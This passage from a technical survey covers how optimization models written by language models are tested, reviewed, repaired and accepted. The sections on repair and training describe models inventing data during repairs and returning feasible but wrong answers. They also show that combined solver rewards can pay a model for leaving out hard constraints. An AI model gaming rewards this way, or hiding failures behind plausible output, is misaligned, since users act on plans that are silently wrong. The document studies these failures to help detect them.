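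The researchers drew 100 problems from NLP4LP, a public collection of optimization word problems, excluded three as ambiguous, and ran each configuration twice. The tests killed 76% of the mutants when OpenAI's o1-preview filled every role and 69% when GPT-4o wrote the auxiliary model. Each figure is based on about 200 mutants, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points by the paper's formula, so the difference may be chance. The agents needed 2.5 to 2.8 rounds on average.

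A high kill rate shows that the tests detect changes in the model, but the tests may still misstate the problem. Suppose the tests and the auxiliary model for the milk shop both omit the expiry rule. The expected cost in the tests is 500, and the model returns it. A mutant that lowers the purchase limits to 110 returns 520, so the tests kill it. The tests appear to work, but a shop that followed the model's plan would run out of milk. This risk is greater because the agent that writes the auxiliary model also reads the tests and can copy a mistake from them.

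About 87 of the 97 final auxiliary models were correct. The other ten or so either passed tests they should have failed or were still failing tests after the last round.

Zadorojniy and colleagues then used tests written by o1-preview to check nine models that GPT-4o had written, chosen because their results differed from the stored answers. Both wrong models failed the tests. One had a reversed inequality, and the other had continuous variables that should have been integers. Of the seven correct models, five passed and two failed. Two wrong models are too few to tell us much about how many errors such tests would miss.

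### Whether a different reviewer helps

The obvious remedy for shared misreadings is a reviewer from another model family, usually one from a different developer, but there is little direct evidence from optimization modeling. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review and revise the work of ORLM, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, accuracy on the complex MAMO problems rose from 38.8% to 59.6%. But accuracy reached 66.7% when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the optimization models, so the gain for ORLM may reflect revision by a more capable model.

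Studies in other fields better isolate the tendency of language models to accept their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), language models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every judge accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how easily each model's wrong answers were accepted overall.

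The reviewer's ability also matters. *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, measures how often a method ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one; guessing would score 0.5. Review by another model scored 0.821 and self-review 0.726. However, GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.64 on theirs. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker reviewer, could not identify the errors of stronger models from other developers. A different model is therefore of little use as a reviewer if it is much weaker than the model that wrote the answer.

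The benefit also varies with the type of error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer from another model family found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, while a reviewer using the author's own model found 48% and 37%. On code, the reviewer from another family found slightly more errors (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms, so its F1 was lower. An optimization model depends on both the meaning of a text and the details of code, so neither result shows which reviewer is better for checking one.

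Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)  =  10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)  ≈  3.5
```

At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors correlate more among accurate models and among those that share a developer or an architecture. Using a reviewer from another developer removes one source of shared errors, but some of them may return if that reviewer is also more accurate.

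Asking the same judge several times mainly removes random mistakes, which may be why five answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash produced fewer false alarms than one. Asking about a claim and its opposite can also reveal mistakes, since a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when language models consistently make the same error. Judges that all take "sells milk from that week's delivery" as background will accept the optimization model without an expiry rule and deny that a constraint is missing, so their answers will not contradict each other.

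## Repair and training with solver feedback

When a check finds an error, most systems return the program to a language model for correction, with a message about what went wrong. That message usually comes from Python or the solver, so it can report a crash or an infeasible model but not a missing rule.

### The usual repair loop

*ORThought* (2025), a system for logistics problems, uses a typical repair loop. It runs the generated program, and if Python or the solver reports an error, a language model reads the error log alongside the problem description, formulas and code. The language model writes a short diagnosis and then a corrected program, which the system runs. The loop ends when the solver returns a status of optimal, infeasible or unbounded, or when the attempts run out.

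Suppose a program for the milk shop misspells a variable name and also lacks the expiry rule. The first run crashes, and the language model uses the error message to fix the misspelling. The second run returns a cost of 500 with the status "optimal". Because this run produces no error message, the loop ends with the expiry rule still missing.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model reflect on its own programs for IndustryOR problems for three rounds. This fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors, which by their definition include infeasible models, but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. The sample was small. Their accuracy figures imply that their version of IndustryOR has 42 problems, so the 21.4% is probably 3 programs out of 14.

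A repair can also remove an error message without solving the problem. ORThought guards against this by keeping the mathematical formulation fixed while it corrects the code, but any error in the formulation then remains. Lian and colleagues saw language models make up data values during repairs, so ReLoop rejects any repair that redefines the data.

### Repairing an infeasible model

Solvers can give more help with an infeasible model than with a crash. They can find an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once but can if any one is dropped. If the cup firm has promised a customer 130 cases a day, the set consists of that promise and the eight-hour limit. ReLoop passes the names and limits of these constraints to the language model.

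The set shows which constraints conflict but not which of them is wrong. The figure of 130 cases may be a misreading, or the firm may have promised that many. Deleting either constraint makes the model feasible. Solvers can also let a plan break constraints at a penalty. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most methods look for the smallest change that restores feasibility, often without accounting for the user's preferences or the model's original purpose.

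The retry loop in *ORPilot* (2026) treats every infeasible or unbounded result as a failure that another attempt might fix. If the request itself is contradictory, the loop uses up its attempts and then reports failure. The paper proposes adding a classifier that first decides whether the problem is in the model or the request. If it is in the request, the tool would stop and explain the conflict to the user.

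A repair that makes the model feasible may be worse than one that fails. ORLoopBench, a 2026 test set by Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang for repair with a solver in the loop, found that regenerating a whole infeasible model can produce a feasible model of the wrong problem. This could easily happen with the milk shop whose deliveries take a week. The faithful model is infeasible, but a language model that keeps rewriting the program until the solver finds a plan may leave the opening stock for the solver to choose. ORThought's loop would stop at "infeasible", which is correct here, but it would also stop there if the language model had invented the constraint that caused the conflict.

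### What ReLoop's repairs achieved

ReLoop has two repair stages. The first regenerates programs that crash or whose models are infeasible or unbounded. The second makes targeted repairs after warnings from the perturbation tests. Each stage allows up to three attempts. The table gives the percentages of feasible and correct answers as Lian and colleagues added the stages.

| Feasible / correct | Claude, retail | DeepSeek, retail | Claude, MAMO | DeepSeek, MAMO |
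|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt only | 93.7 / 31.1 | 53.2 / 3.7 | 95.6 / 73.9 | 87.7 / 59.6 |
| With the first repair stage | 99.5 / 31.1 | 97.4 / 5.8 | 98.0 / 75.4 | 88.7 / 60.6 |
| With both stages | 100.0 / 31.1 | 97.4 / 5.8 | 98.0 / 79.8 | 88.7 / 62.6 |

On the retail problems, the repairs gave Claude 12 more feasible answers but no more correct ones, so its feasibility–correctness gap widened from 62.6 to 68.9 points. DeepSeek gained 84 feasible answers but only four correct ones, and its final gap was 91.6 points, slightly larger than the 90.6 with direct generation. In most of these cases, the repair replaced a visible failure with a feasible but wrong answer.

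Error messages help more when the underlying model is sound. On IndustryOR, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 50% with direct generation to 62% with ReLoop, mainly because the first stage repaired programs that had failed to run. On MAMO, Claude gained most from the perturbation stage.

### A rule that can undo the right repair

ReLoop undoes a repair and makes no more if the new program crashes, has a worse status or changes the optimal value by more than 4%. This is meant to protect programs that were already correct.

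In the milk example, this rule would undo the correct repair. Adding the missing expiry rule raises the reported cost from 500 to 620, a change of 24%, so ReLoop would restore the faulty program. Small changes can accumulate over the three attempts, but three increases of 4% would bring the cost only to about 562, still below 620.

If the week 2 price were 3.20 instead of 5, the same repair would raise the cost by 2.8%, from 428 to 440, so the rule would keep the repair. The rule therefore tends to keep a repair only when the error it fixes has little effect on the cost.

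The paper states the 4% limit in its main text, algorithm and appendix, with no exception for repairs prompted by a perturbation test. If the software works as described, the 11 MAMO answers that the perturbation stage corrected were at most about 13% off beforehand. That is possible, but another result doesn't fit the description. Adding the perturbation stage raised Claude's execution rate on the retail problems from 99.5% to 100%, although in the printed algorithm only programs that already run reach that stage. Either the software differs from the algorithm or the two figures come from separate runs.

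The 4% rule may also explain some of the failures on IndustryOR. Lian and colleagues found that 47% of the answers they examined were more than 10% away from the reference value, and attributed these to fundamental misunderstandings that three attempts could not repair. But if the language model had fully corrected one of these programs in a single step, the rule would have undone the correction.

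The rule also does not fully protect correct programs. On MAMO, the perturbation stage turned two of Claude's correct answers into wrong ones, although Lian and colleagues write that improvement is guaranteed by design and the totals in their table never fall during the repair stages. A repair that changes a correct answer by 3% can make it wrong, at a tolerance of one part in a million, without triggering the rule.

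### Rebuilding the requirements from the code

Instead of relying on the solver's response, a repair method can compare the program with the problem description. *SAC-Opt* does this one requirement at a time:

1. A language model lists the parameters, variables, constraints and objective in the description.
2. Fixed templates turn the parameters and variables into code. A language model writes the code for the objective and for each constraint separately.
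3. A language model reads each of these pieces of code and describes in words what it requires.
4. The system compares this description with the original requirement. If they differ, it rewrites only that piece of code and checks again, for up to five rounds.
5. Once the pieces are assembled, the system runs the program and fixes any crashes.

Suppose the code requires the milk shop to buy *at least* 120 units a week, but the original list contains a maximum. Step 3 describes the code's constraint as a minimum, which doesn't match the list, so the system rewrites the constraint. The method cannot find a requirement that step 1 missed.

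With GPT-4o, this correction raised accuracy on the complex MAMO problems from 63.8% to 79.6%. Across seven test sets, it added 8.5 points on average, compared with 3.5 points from fixing crashes. The gain depends on the quality of the comparison. When the researchers replaced the language model in step 4 with a program that measures sentence similarity, accuracy on these problems was only 65.3%. Sentence similarity is probably a poor guide because a rule and its reverse use nearly the same words. The researchers did not check either method against human judgments of individual requirements.

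SAC-Opt did less well in tests by Wu and colleagues. It solved 48.1% of their problems, compared with 44.8% for a plain prompt that asks for a model and then code. It did worse than the plain prompt on three of the six test sets.

### Searching with a trained judge

SemOPT, by Zhou and colleagues, scores whole programs. It uses a *reward model*, a small language model that reads a description and a program and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well they fit. The researchers trained it on 8,254 pairs of programs, each with one program labeled correct and one labeled incorrect for the same problem. Training minimizes

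```
−log σ(R_correct − R_incorrect),     where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here R is the score before conversion to the 0–1 scale. The loss shrinks as the correct program's score increases relative to the other program's.

For a new problem, SemOPT writes one program, fixes any crash and accepts the program if it scores above 0.6. Otherwise it searches, varying the modeling strategy first, then the formulas and finally the code. It spends more attempts on branches whose finished programs have scored well. If the strategy was wrong, SemOPT can go back and change it instead of patching the equations.

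One IndustryOR problem allows a factory to meet demand late. SemOPT's reward model scored a program with a variable for late deliveries at 0.56 and one without it at 0.44. Both programs ran, so the solver's status could not have distinguished them. In another test, the researchers changed a problem description so that it no longer required whole quantities of food, but left the program unchanged. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.41, which suggests that the reward model responds to the description.

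| Correct answers | IndustryOR | Complex MAMO | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 59.5% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| SemOPT's hierarchy with a general language model as judge | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| SemOPT, program chosen by the reward model | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |
| SemOPT, any candidate correct | 66.7% | 86.5% | 72.2% |

The paper reports an average gain of 7.6 points over the best competitor on these sets. That figure comes from the last row, which counts a problem as solved if any of SemOPT's candidates is correct. A user without an answer key cannot tell which candidate is correct. With the program that the reward model chose, the average gain is 3.7 points, and the gain on IndustryOR is two problems. The second and third rows are more useful to compare because they differ only in the judge. Training the judge added 4.5 to 5.6 points.

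SemOPT still got 40 problems wrong in these three sets. Of these errors, 28 were in the formulas, 9 in the modeling strategy and only 3 in the code. Better crash handling would therefore fix few of them.

### Keeping the parts that are right

Rewriting a program can break parts that were correct. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues presented OPT-Kraken, which limits each repair to the parts that need it. It first extracts the requirements and data from the problem description without using the generated model. It then checks whether the model covers every requirement, whether the description supports everything in the model, whether the code matches the formulas, and whether both use the right data. Each error report must quote the passage that the model contradicts.

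The evidence determines how much OPT-Kraken may change. It can correct only the code, edit parts of the model and the code that depends on them, or rebuild the whole model. If the evidence is unclear, it normally leaves the program unchanged. For local edits, it lists what may change and what must stay the same. In one example, the description requires 5B ≥ 2A, but both the formulas and the code contain 5B ≤ 2A. The repair may reverse the inequality but not change the coefficients, the objective or the other constraints.

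OPT-Kraken adopts a repair only if the new program runs and passes an audit against the problem description. The audit does not use the optimal value, so a repair that adds the expiry rule to the milk shop model could pass if the description supports the rule, even though the cost rises from 500 to 620.

Of the 801 DeepSeek V4 Flash outputs, 442 had a wrong value. OPT-Kraken corrected 163 of these and broke 2 of the 359 correct ones, which raised accuracy from 44.8% to 64.9%. A single prompt asking for a repair reached 56.4%. Two more elaborate prompts corrected about a quarter of the wrong outputs, but broke 2.8% and 8.4% of the correct ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single prompt corrected 7.9% of the wrong outputs and broke 6.6% of the correct ones, so accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. OPT-Kraken raised it to 65.7%.

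Reviewers also compared 330 of the DeepSeek outputs with the problem text before and after repair, without knowing which version they were reading. The number of faithful outputs rose from 9 to 171. This increase is better evidence than a value match that the repairs improved the models themselves. However, 159 outputs were still unfaithful after repair, even though the system had flagged all 330 for examination.

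### When a repair makes the formulas and code agree

ORSMT, by Zhang and colleagues, repairs mismatches between the formulas and the code. It can rebuild either one from the other, and adopts a result only after a logic solver proves that the two describe the same problem. Across the 18,204 Qwen2.5 outputs, the repairs raised the share with matching formulas and code from 43.2% to 88.2%. Only 40.2% of the outputs also had the correct answer, so more than half of the matching outputs were still wrong.

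The study also compared other repair methods on the same outputs, of which 27.1% were correct at the start. ReLoop raised this to 31.7% without losing any correct answers. Opt-Verifier, the system of reviewing agents by Liu and colleagues, reached 38.9% but lost 511 answers that had been correct. ORSMT reached 40.2% and lost none, but in this comparison it kept any finite value that the original program had returned, so its additional correct answers must have come from programs that returned no value. Keeping the original value protects correct answers more strictly than ReLoop's 4% limit, but it also prevents ORSMT from correcting silent failures, where the program returns a wrong value.

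### What different training rewards leave unpunished

Solver feedback can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many programs, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that earned high rewards. SIRL is the best-known example in optimization modeling. According to Zhou and colleagues, its rewards depend on syntax, feasibility and the quality of the solution. *OptiRepair* (2026) uses solver-checked rewards to train small language models that repair supply-chain models. It also tests whether a repaired model makes operational sense, since a feasible plan may not.

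The next table shows which programs for the milk shop would earn each of three simple rewards.

| Program | Runs | Feasible | Matches the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled variable name | No | No | No |
| One limit of 120 for both weeks together | Yes | No | No |
| Expiry rule missing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purchase limits missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful model when deliveries take a week | Yes | No | Yes, if the key records "infeasible" |

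A reward for running penalizes no modeling errors. A reward for feasibility penalizes only errors that make the model infeasible, and it also penalizes the faithful model in the last row. A reward for matching the value is much stricter, but it still misses constraints that do not bind on the training data.

Combining these rewards can make it pay to leave out difficult rules. Suppose a program earns one point for a feasible answer and another for the correct value. A language model codes a certain rule correctly with probability q, and if it makes a mistake, the program fails and earns nothing. Let s be the probability that leaving the rule out does not change the optimal value. The expected rewards are:

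```
include the rule:     2q
leave it out:         1 + s
```

Leaving the rule out earns a higher expected reward whenever q, the probability that the language model writes the rule correctly, is below (1 + s)/2, where s is the probability that the value stays correct without the rule. In Li and Hai's experiment, 42% of the mutants with a missing constraint kept the correct value. If s is 0.42, the language model does better by omitting any rule that it gets right less than 71% of the time. If only the value is rewarded, that threshold falls to 42%. The point values are invented for illustration, and the calculation shows that an incentive exists, not that SIRL or any other language model has learned to respond to it.

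The evidence on SIRL's behavior is mixed. In the *OptArgus* data, 65% of SIRL's faulty outputs still matched the stored value, an unusually high share. Zhou and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared SIRL with SemOPT on 100 linear programs that had reference formulations. Of the 38 SIRL models that matched on value, 36 were correct, compared with 47 of 49 for SemOPT. One of SemOPT's two false matches treated a required investment of 200,000 yuan as an upper limit, and the best plan happened to spend the full amount. With only two false matches per system, this test is too small to rule out a modest difference.

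Training with solver rewards doesn't ensure feasible answers on unfamiliar problems. With direct generation, the 32-billion-parameter version of SIRL returned no feasible answers on the retail problems, and ReLoop raised its execution rate only to 1.6%.

Training a language model to answer in one fixed format may also make it harder to use in a repair system that expects another. OptMATH-32B, which was trained on about 17,000 worked examples, solved 56.2% of the MAMO problems in its own format but only 30.0% with ReLoop's structured prompt. The new format made 84 programs crash and lost 65 correct answers.

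### How the judge learns what is correct

SemOPT's reward model was designed to detect semantic errors that a solver does not detect, but its training labels come largely from comparing each program's value with a stored answer. Zhou and colleagues labeled a program correct if its value was within one part in a million of that answer. At a week 2 price of 2.5, the milk program without an expiry rule would be labeled correct.

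They partly made up for this by inserting errors into correct programs and labeling the results incorrect, whatever value they returned. These altered programs can train the reward model to detect a missing constraint even when that constraint does not bind. As a result, however, the milk program could appear under either label. It would be labeled correct if a language model wrote it, because the value matches, but incorrect if the researchers produced it by deleting the expiry rule from a faithful program.

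Wrong answer keys can also cause training examples to be mislabeled. The training problems come from OR-Instruct, a collection in which the OptiMind team replaced 602 of 2,700 stored answers. Unless Zhou and colleagues used corrected answers, some faithful programs were probably labeled incorrect in the training data.

The effect on the final results seems limited. On six problems in the three harder test sets, SemOPT produced a correct candidate but the reward model chose a wrong one. These six problems account for the whole difference between the last two rows of the SemOPT table. However, candidates were counted as correct based on a value match, so this comparison cannot reveal programs that reach the right value with the wrong model.

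Training can penalize such programs if the reward depends on more than the objective value. For vehicle routing, Luo and colleagues already score training attempts partly by constraint injection, which tests a program with permitted and forbidden plans. Extending this to other kinds of problems would require many such plans.

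## What users should require before acting on a result

The checks described so far compare a generated model with a written description, or with an answer key or reference model derived from it, so they cannot detect a rule that the description omits. Suppose the milk shop's refrigerator holds only 90 units, but nobody wrote this down because everyone who works there knows it. The model that matches the description still passes every check, but its solution is to buy 100 units in week 2, and ten of them don't fit in the refrigerator.

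### What the description leaves open

*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem description complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same formulation. If a factory has 15,000 production hours available, that figure is clearly an upper limit. A demand for 1,000 units is less clear, because the factory may have to meet it exactly or be able to deliver some units late.

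Another commonly missing detail is whether a courier has to return to the depot. Suppose one customer lives 10 km east of the depot and another 2 km west. With a return trip, the route is 24 km in either order. If the courier goes home from the last stop instead, the route is 14 km when the western customer is first and 22 km when the eastern one is. A model that wrongly includes the return trip gives both orders the same length, so the solver may choose the one that is actually longer.

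To measure how well language models notice such gaps, Ge and colleagues removed 178 requirements from 100 complete problems. The language model could question a simulated user, who knew the missing facts but revealed only what the model asked about. A run succeeded if the language model raised every important missing requirement before declaring itself ready to write the formulas. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the four language models tested, succeeding in 58.3% of runs. Runs also averaged between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions, depending on the language model and the question format. A silent assumption is a requirement that the language model treated as settled without asking.

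Asking more questions helped to a limited extent. InterOPT, the researchers' own method, keeps a list of unresolved gaps and asks about them one at a time. With multiple-choice questions, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the average number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10.0. With free-form questions, the success rate reached only 53.8%, and InterOPT stopped too early in 40.6% of runs. A real manager may volunteer facts that the simulated user withheld, but may also forget some or not know the answer.

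A problem description can also be missing numbers. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) describes a system that compares every number in the generated program with the description. A number that appears only in the program is probably a guess, so the system asks the user for the true value. In tests on 1,723 problems with influential numbers removed, it asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem, depending on the test set, and then matched the known optimal value in 27.0% to 87.6% of cases. Although the simulated user always supplied the exact number, using a weaker language model to write the program lowered the match rate by 27.8 to 54.8 percentage points, so complete data do not make up for a wrong formulation.

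Some preferences are hard to state in advance. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), the language model lacks the weights the decision-maker gives to each goal, and it has to decide when to ask, when to propose a plan and when to challenge an assumption. A manager who cannot say how many minutes of overtime are worth accepting to avoid a late delivery may still recognize a bad trade-off in a finished schedule.

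### How operations researchers validate models

The question is much older than language models. *Model validation in operations research* (Landry, Malouin and Oral, 1983) distinguished several kinds of validity. *In search of a valid view of model validation for operations research* (1993), the introduction to a journal's special issue, discussed why the problem keeps coming back. In the same issue, Oral and Kettani (1993) separated the managerial situation, the conceptual model of it, the formal model and the decision. A written description corresponds roughly to the conceptual model, so tests against the description can show whether the formulas fit the conceptual model, but not whether the conceptual model fits the situation.

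Optimization models are especially hard to validate because they recommend what people should do. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but nobody can observe the correct delivery plan. *The role of validation in optimization models for forest management*, a review of 46 studies, therefore proposes a convention in which people who know the real problem judge whether the recommendations are plausible, and the modelers apply at least one other validation technique and explain how the model serves its stated purpose. Foresters can seldom run a trial because their plans cover decades, but a company that manages inventory or packs boxes usually can, by following the recommended plan in one small part of the business and comparing the results with normal practice.

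### Who checks the model in practice

In the best-documented deployments, experts build the optimization model. Microsoft uses an expert-built tool to assign servers to its data centers. Planners can ask, for example, what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier, and GPT-4 translates the question into a small change to the existing model. The solver's new plan is used only for comparison with the current one. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023), which describes the first version, answering one such question used to take more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

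Microsoft's research and product teams checked the system against prepared questions. According to Zadorojniy and colleagues, the developers wrote five scenarios with known optimal solutions and used templates to generate thousands of similar questions. Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, report about 90% accuracy on test questions and an estimated 23% reduction in the time planners spend investigating the tool's decisions. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, a planner who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also wrote that no appropriate tools yet existed to validate a complete model written by a language model.

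The online retailer JD.com has deployed a planning assistant in a supply chain with more than 10 million products. The assistant writes code to analyze data and can call forecasting and analysis functions that the company has already validated. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* that weekly analysis time fell by about 40%, the share of plans that deviated by less than 5% rose by 22%, and the rate at which stock met orders rose by 2% to 3%. These business results are useful, but they don't show how often the generated code was right. Other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

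*Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) presents a case study of a US retailer in which a language model takes requests and explains results, while an expert-written optimization model decides how to move stock between distribution centers. Expert-written models still need to be checked. The inventory equations printed in the paper add the units a center receives but never subtract the units it sends. Suppose one center has 50 units, another has none, and each has demand for 50. Under these equations, the first can send 50 units to the second and still serve its own customers, so neither has a shortage, even though total demand is 100 units and only 50 exist. The retailer's program may well contain the correct equation.

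The evidence for systems that write the whole model comes mostly from test problems. *ORPilot*, designed for business use, solved 75% of the IndustryOR problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its practical evidence is three supply-chain problems with realistically sized data. *ORThought* relies on a collection of logistics problems with annotated reference models. None of these papers describes a loss caused by a silent failure, and no public record of one seems to exist. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because a plan that costs 5% too much looks like any other plan, and a company that discovers the cause has little reason to publish it.

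### An acceptance procedure

Before acting on a generated model, a company can take seven steps, each of which finds errors that some of the others miss.

| Step | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user approves a restated list of requirements | Misread text, unwritten rules, silent assumptions | Mistakes in the formulas or code |
| 2. The program reads its data from separate files | Miscopied or invented numbers | Wrong data, or a correct number in the wrong place |
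| 3. Someone works out small cases by hand | Missing rules, reversed inequalities, wrong units | Rules that the cases do not involve |
| 4. The model replays past decisions | Unnecessary constraints, missing costs, implausible savings | Errors that matter only in new situations |
| 5. The tester changes the data | Limits and costs with the wrong effect or none | Many rules without a number of their own |
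| 6. Experts review the plan and the model | Impractical plans, wrong structure | Assumptions that the experts share |
| 7. The company monitors results after release | Changed conditions, errors that become active | Losses that occur before anyone notices |

For the first step, *ORPilot* interviews the user before it writes any formulas, asking at most one question per turn. It then summarizes the objective, decisions, constraints and data for the user to correct. Such a summary is easier to check if it separates what the user said from what the system assumed and states each rule concretely. For example, "Milk bought in week 1 cannot be sold in week 2" is easier to confirm than "the model handles perishability". The summary should also make vague goals specific. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks to use a factory "better", which could mean at lower cost, with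 higher output or with a steadier workload.

Keeping the data in files means the language model doesn't have to copy every number. It also makes the later steps easier, because a tester can change a file without editing the program. But someone still has to check how the program prepares the data. *ORPilot* can calculate distances from coordinates or add up orders to get weekly demand. If it uses straight-line distances where trucks have to drive around a lake, or counts orders by the day they were placed instead of the delivery day, the plan can be wrong even when the formulas are right.

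Bilkent University's *Suggested Steps to Perform Verification and Validation* (2021), a guide for engineering students, recommends simplified cases that someone can solve by other means. The data can be made up, and the best cases are those where the answer depends on one rule. For the milk shop, suppose customers want no milk in week 1 and 10 units in week 2. Milk costs 1 per unit in week 1 and 100 in week 2, and storage costs 1. Because milk doesn't keep, the minimum cost is 1,000. A model without the expiry rule returns 20. The two-center example would expose the error in the printed equations for the retailer's distribution centers just as quickly.

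One way to test a model against past decisions is to enter a plan that the company actually followed. If the plan is infeasible in the model, the model may contain a constraint that doesn't exist in practice. If the model calculates a different cost from the one in the accounts, a cost or another number is probably wrong. The Bilkent guide suggests doing this with a delivery route whose length the drivers have measured. This test seldom finds missing constraints, because experienced planners already follow the unwritten rules, so their plans are feasible even in a model that omits those rules.

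The second test is to use the model to generate a plan for a past period and compare it with what was actually done. If the milk shop spent 620 and the model's plan has a calculated cost of 500, the manager should ask why nobody ever saved that 19%. Nobody may have thought of the cheaper plan, but in this example the milk would have spoiled under it.

Before changing the data to test a model, the tester should write down the expected result. A person who knows the business can often say whether the cost should change. The Bilkent guide suggests raising demand indefinitely or changing one limit in steps. Passing solver tests that lack a reference model is not enough for acceptance, since such tests detected less than a third of the inserted errors in Li and Hai's experiment. A strange answer to an extreme test isn't always a fault if the company will never use the model under such conditions.

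How much expert review a model needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the company could reverse it. If the shop can correct next week's order, having the manager look over the plan may be enough. A company choosing warehouse sites for ten years should have an operations researcher who did not write the model read the formulas, and have people from the warehouses examine the plan. A language model can suggest points for them to check, but it should not reject optimization models on its own, because such reviewers flag many correct ones as wrong.

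Microsoft's approach to release is a good example. The company started with the most common questions, tells planners which types of question the tool supports, and monitors its accuracy before adding more types.

### One plan or a program that runs every day

For one-off advice, the user needs a good plan, and an error in the model matters only if it affects that plan. It can be enough to check the plan against the real rules, recalculate its cost and compare that with the cost of what the company would otherwise do. If the plan follows every rule and costs less, the company gains by using it, even if an unnecessary constraint in the model rules out a better one.

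A program that runs every day has to be right for data that nobody has seen yet. Without the expiry rule, the milk program could return the right cost for months while the week 2 price stays low, and then leave the shop short when the price rises. Suppose an inactive error has a 1% chance of becoming active on any given day, independently of other days. Over 250 working days, the chance that it does so at least once is:

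```
1 − 0.99^250  ≈  92%
```

Data can change much more often than once a day. In 2023, Microsoft's tool loaded new data every hour.

Companies can reduce this risk in three ways. They can have a separate program check every plan against the real rules before anyone acts on it. This program is usually easier to write than the optimization model because it only has to test a given plan. They can also record the range of data used in testing and have someone review the plan whenever the data leave that range or a constraint binds for the first time. Finally, they should approve one version of the model and keep it. *ORPilot* can save the formulation in a file that ordinary software turns into code for any of five solvers, without calling a language model again. Running that file on a second solver tests the solver and the code but not the formulation. If a language model later changes the formulas,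 the company needs to repeat the acceptance tests.

### What a flag costs and what it saves

Checks also cost time. Li and Hai calculate when their solver tests are worth using, on the assumption that reviewing a flagged model costs 1 and releasing a wrong model costs ρ. Qwen2.5-7B generated 5,769 usable models for their four test sets, and 3,804 of these had the wrong optimal value. The tests flagged 1,094 models, including 778 of the wrong ones, so 3,026 wrong models got through. If a review always identifies a wrong model, the total costs are:

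```
release everything:           3,804ρ
review the flagged models:    1,094 + 3,026ρ
review every model:           5,769
```

Reviewing the flagged models is cheaper than releasing everything when 778ρ exceeds 1,094, or ρ exceeds 1.41. A company would therefore benefit from the tests even if a wrong model cost only one and a half times as much as a review.

Li and Hai leave out the third option, reviewing every model, which by their figures is the cheapest once ρ exceeds about 1.54. Their tests are therefore the cheapest option only when ρ is between about 1.41 and 1.54. The range is narrow because 71% of the flagged models were wrong, but so were 65% of the others. When a language model is wrong this often, a missing flag gives little reassurance. Li and Hai also find that their version of ReLoop's detector, which raises more than three times as many flags, costs less than their own tests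 once ρ reaches 1.75, but at that point reviewing every model costs less than either.

The figure of 1.41 depends heavily on how often the language model is wrong. Let w be the share of wrong models, r the share of wrong models that the tests flag, and f the share of correct models that they flag. Reviewing the flagged models pays if:

```
ρ  >  1 + (f/r) × (1 − w)/w
```

In Li and Hai's data, 66% of the models were wrong (w), and the tests flagged 20.5% of the wrong models (r) and 16.1% of the correct ones (f). If the flagging rates stayed the same but only 10% of models were wrong, ρ would have to exceed 8. If 1% were wrong, it would have to exceed 79. The flagging rates also vary with the language model. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the models for the complex MAMO problems, every flagged model had the wrong value, so a review would be worthwhile whenever ρ was above 1.

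The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss an error. If they recognize only 80% of the wrong models they review, the threshold rises from 1.41 to 1.76. The calculation also treats all wrong models as equally harmful, although a missing safety limit can do far more harm than an unnecessary variable. Missing constraints, which the tests cannot detect without a reference model, may be among the most harmful mistakes.

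For a program in daily use, ρ also grows with time. If a wrong model loses the company a tenth of the cost of a review each day, the total loss passes 1.41 times that cost on the 15th day.

### What to report beside the execution rate

To judge whether to act on a feasible answer, a buyer needs more than the execution rate from the vendor or researcher:

- *Correct answers among the feasible ones*, with the counts. Correct reports that a problem is infeasible belong in a separate figure.
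- *The standard of correctness*, including the tolerance and the version of the answer key. Experts should also read a sample of the models that match the stored value, and the report should state how many of those were faithful.
- *The errors each check finds, by type*, together with the share of correct models it flags and whether it had a reference model.
- *The effect of repair*, with separate counts of the wrong answers it corrected and the correct answers it broke.
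- *Questions and assumptions*, meaning how many questions the system asks, how many missing requirements it recovers and how often it fills a gap without asking.

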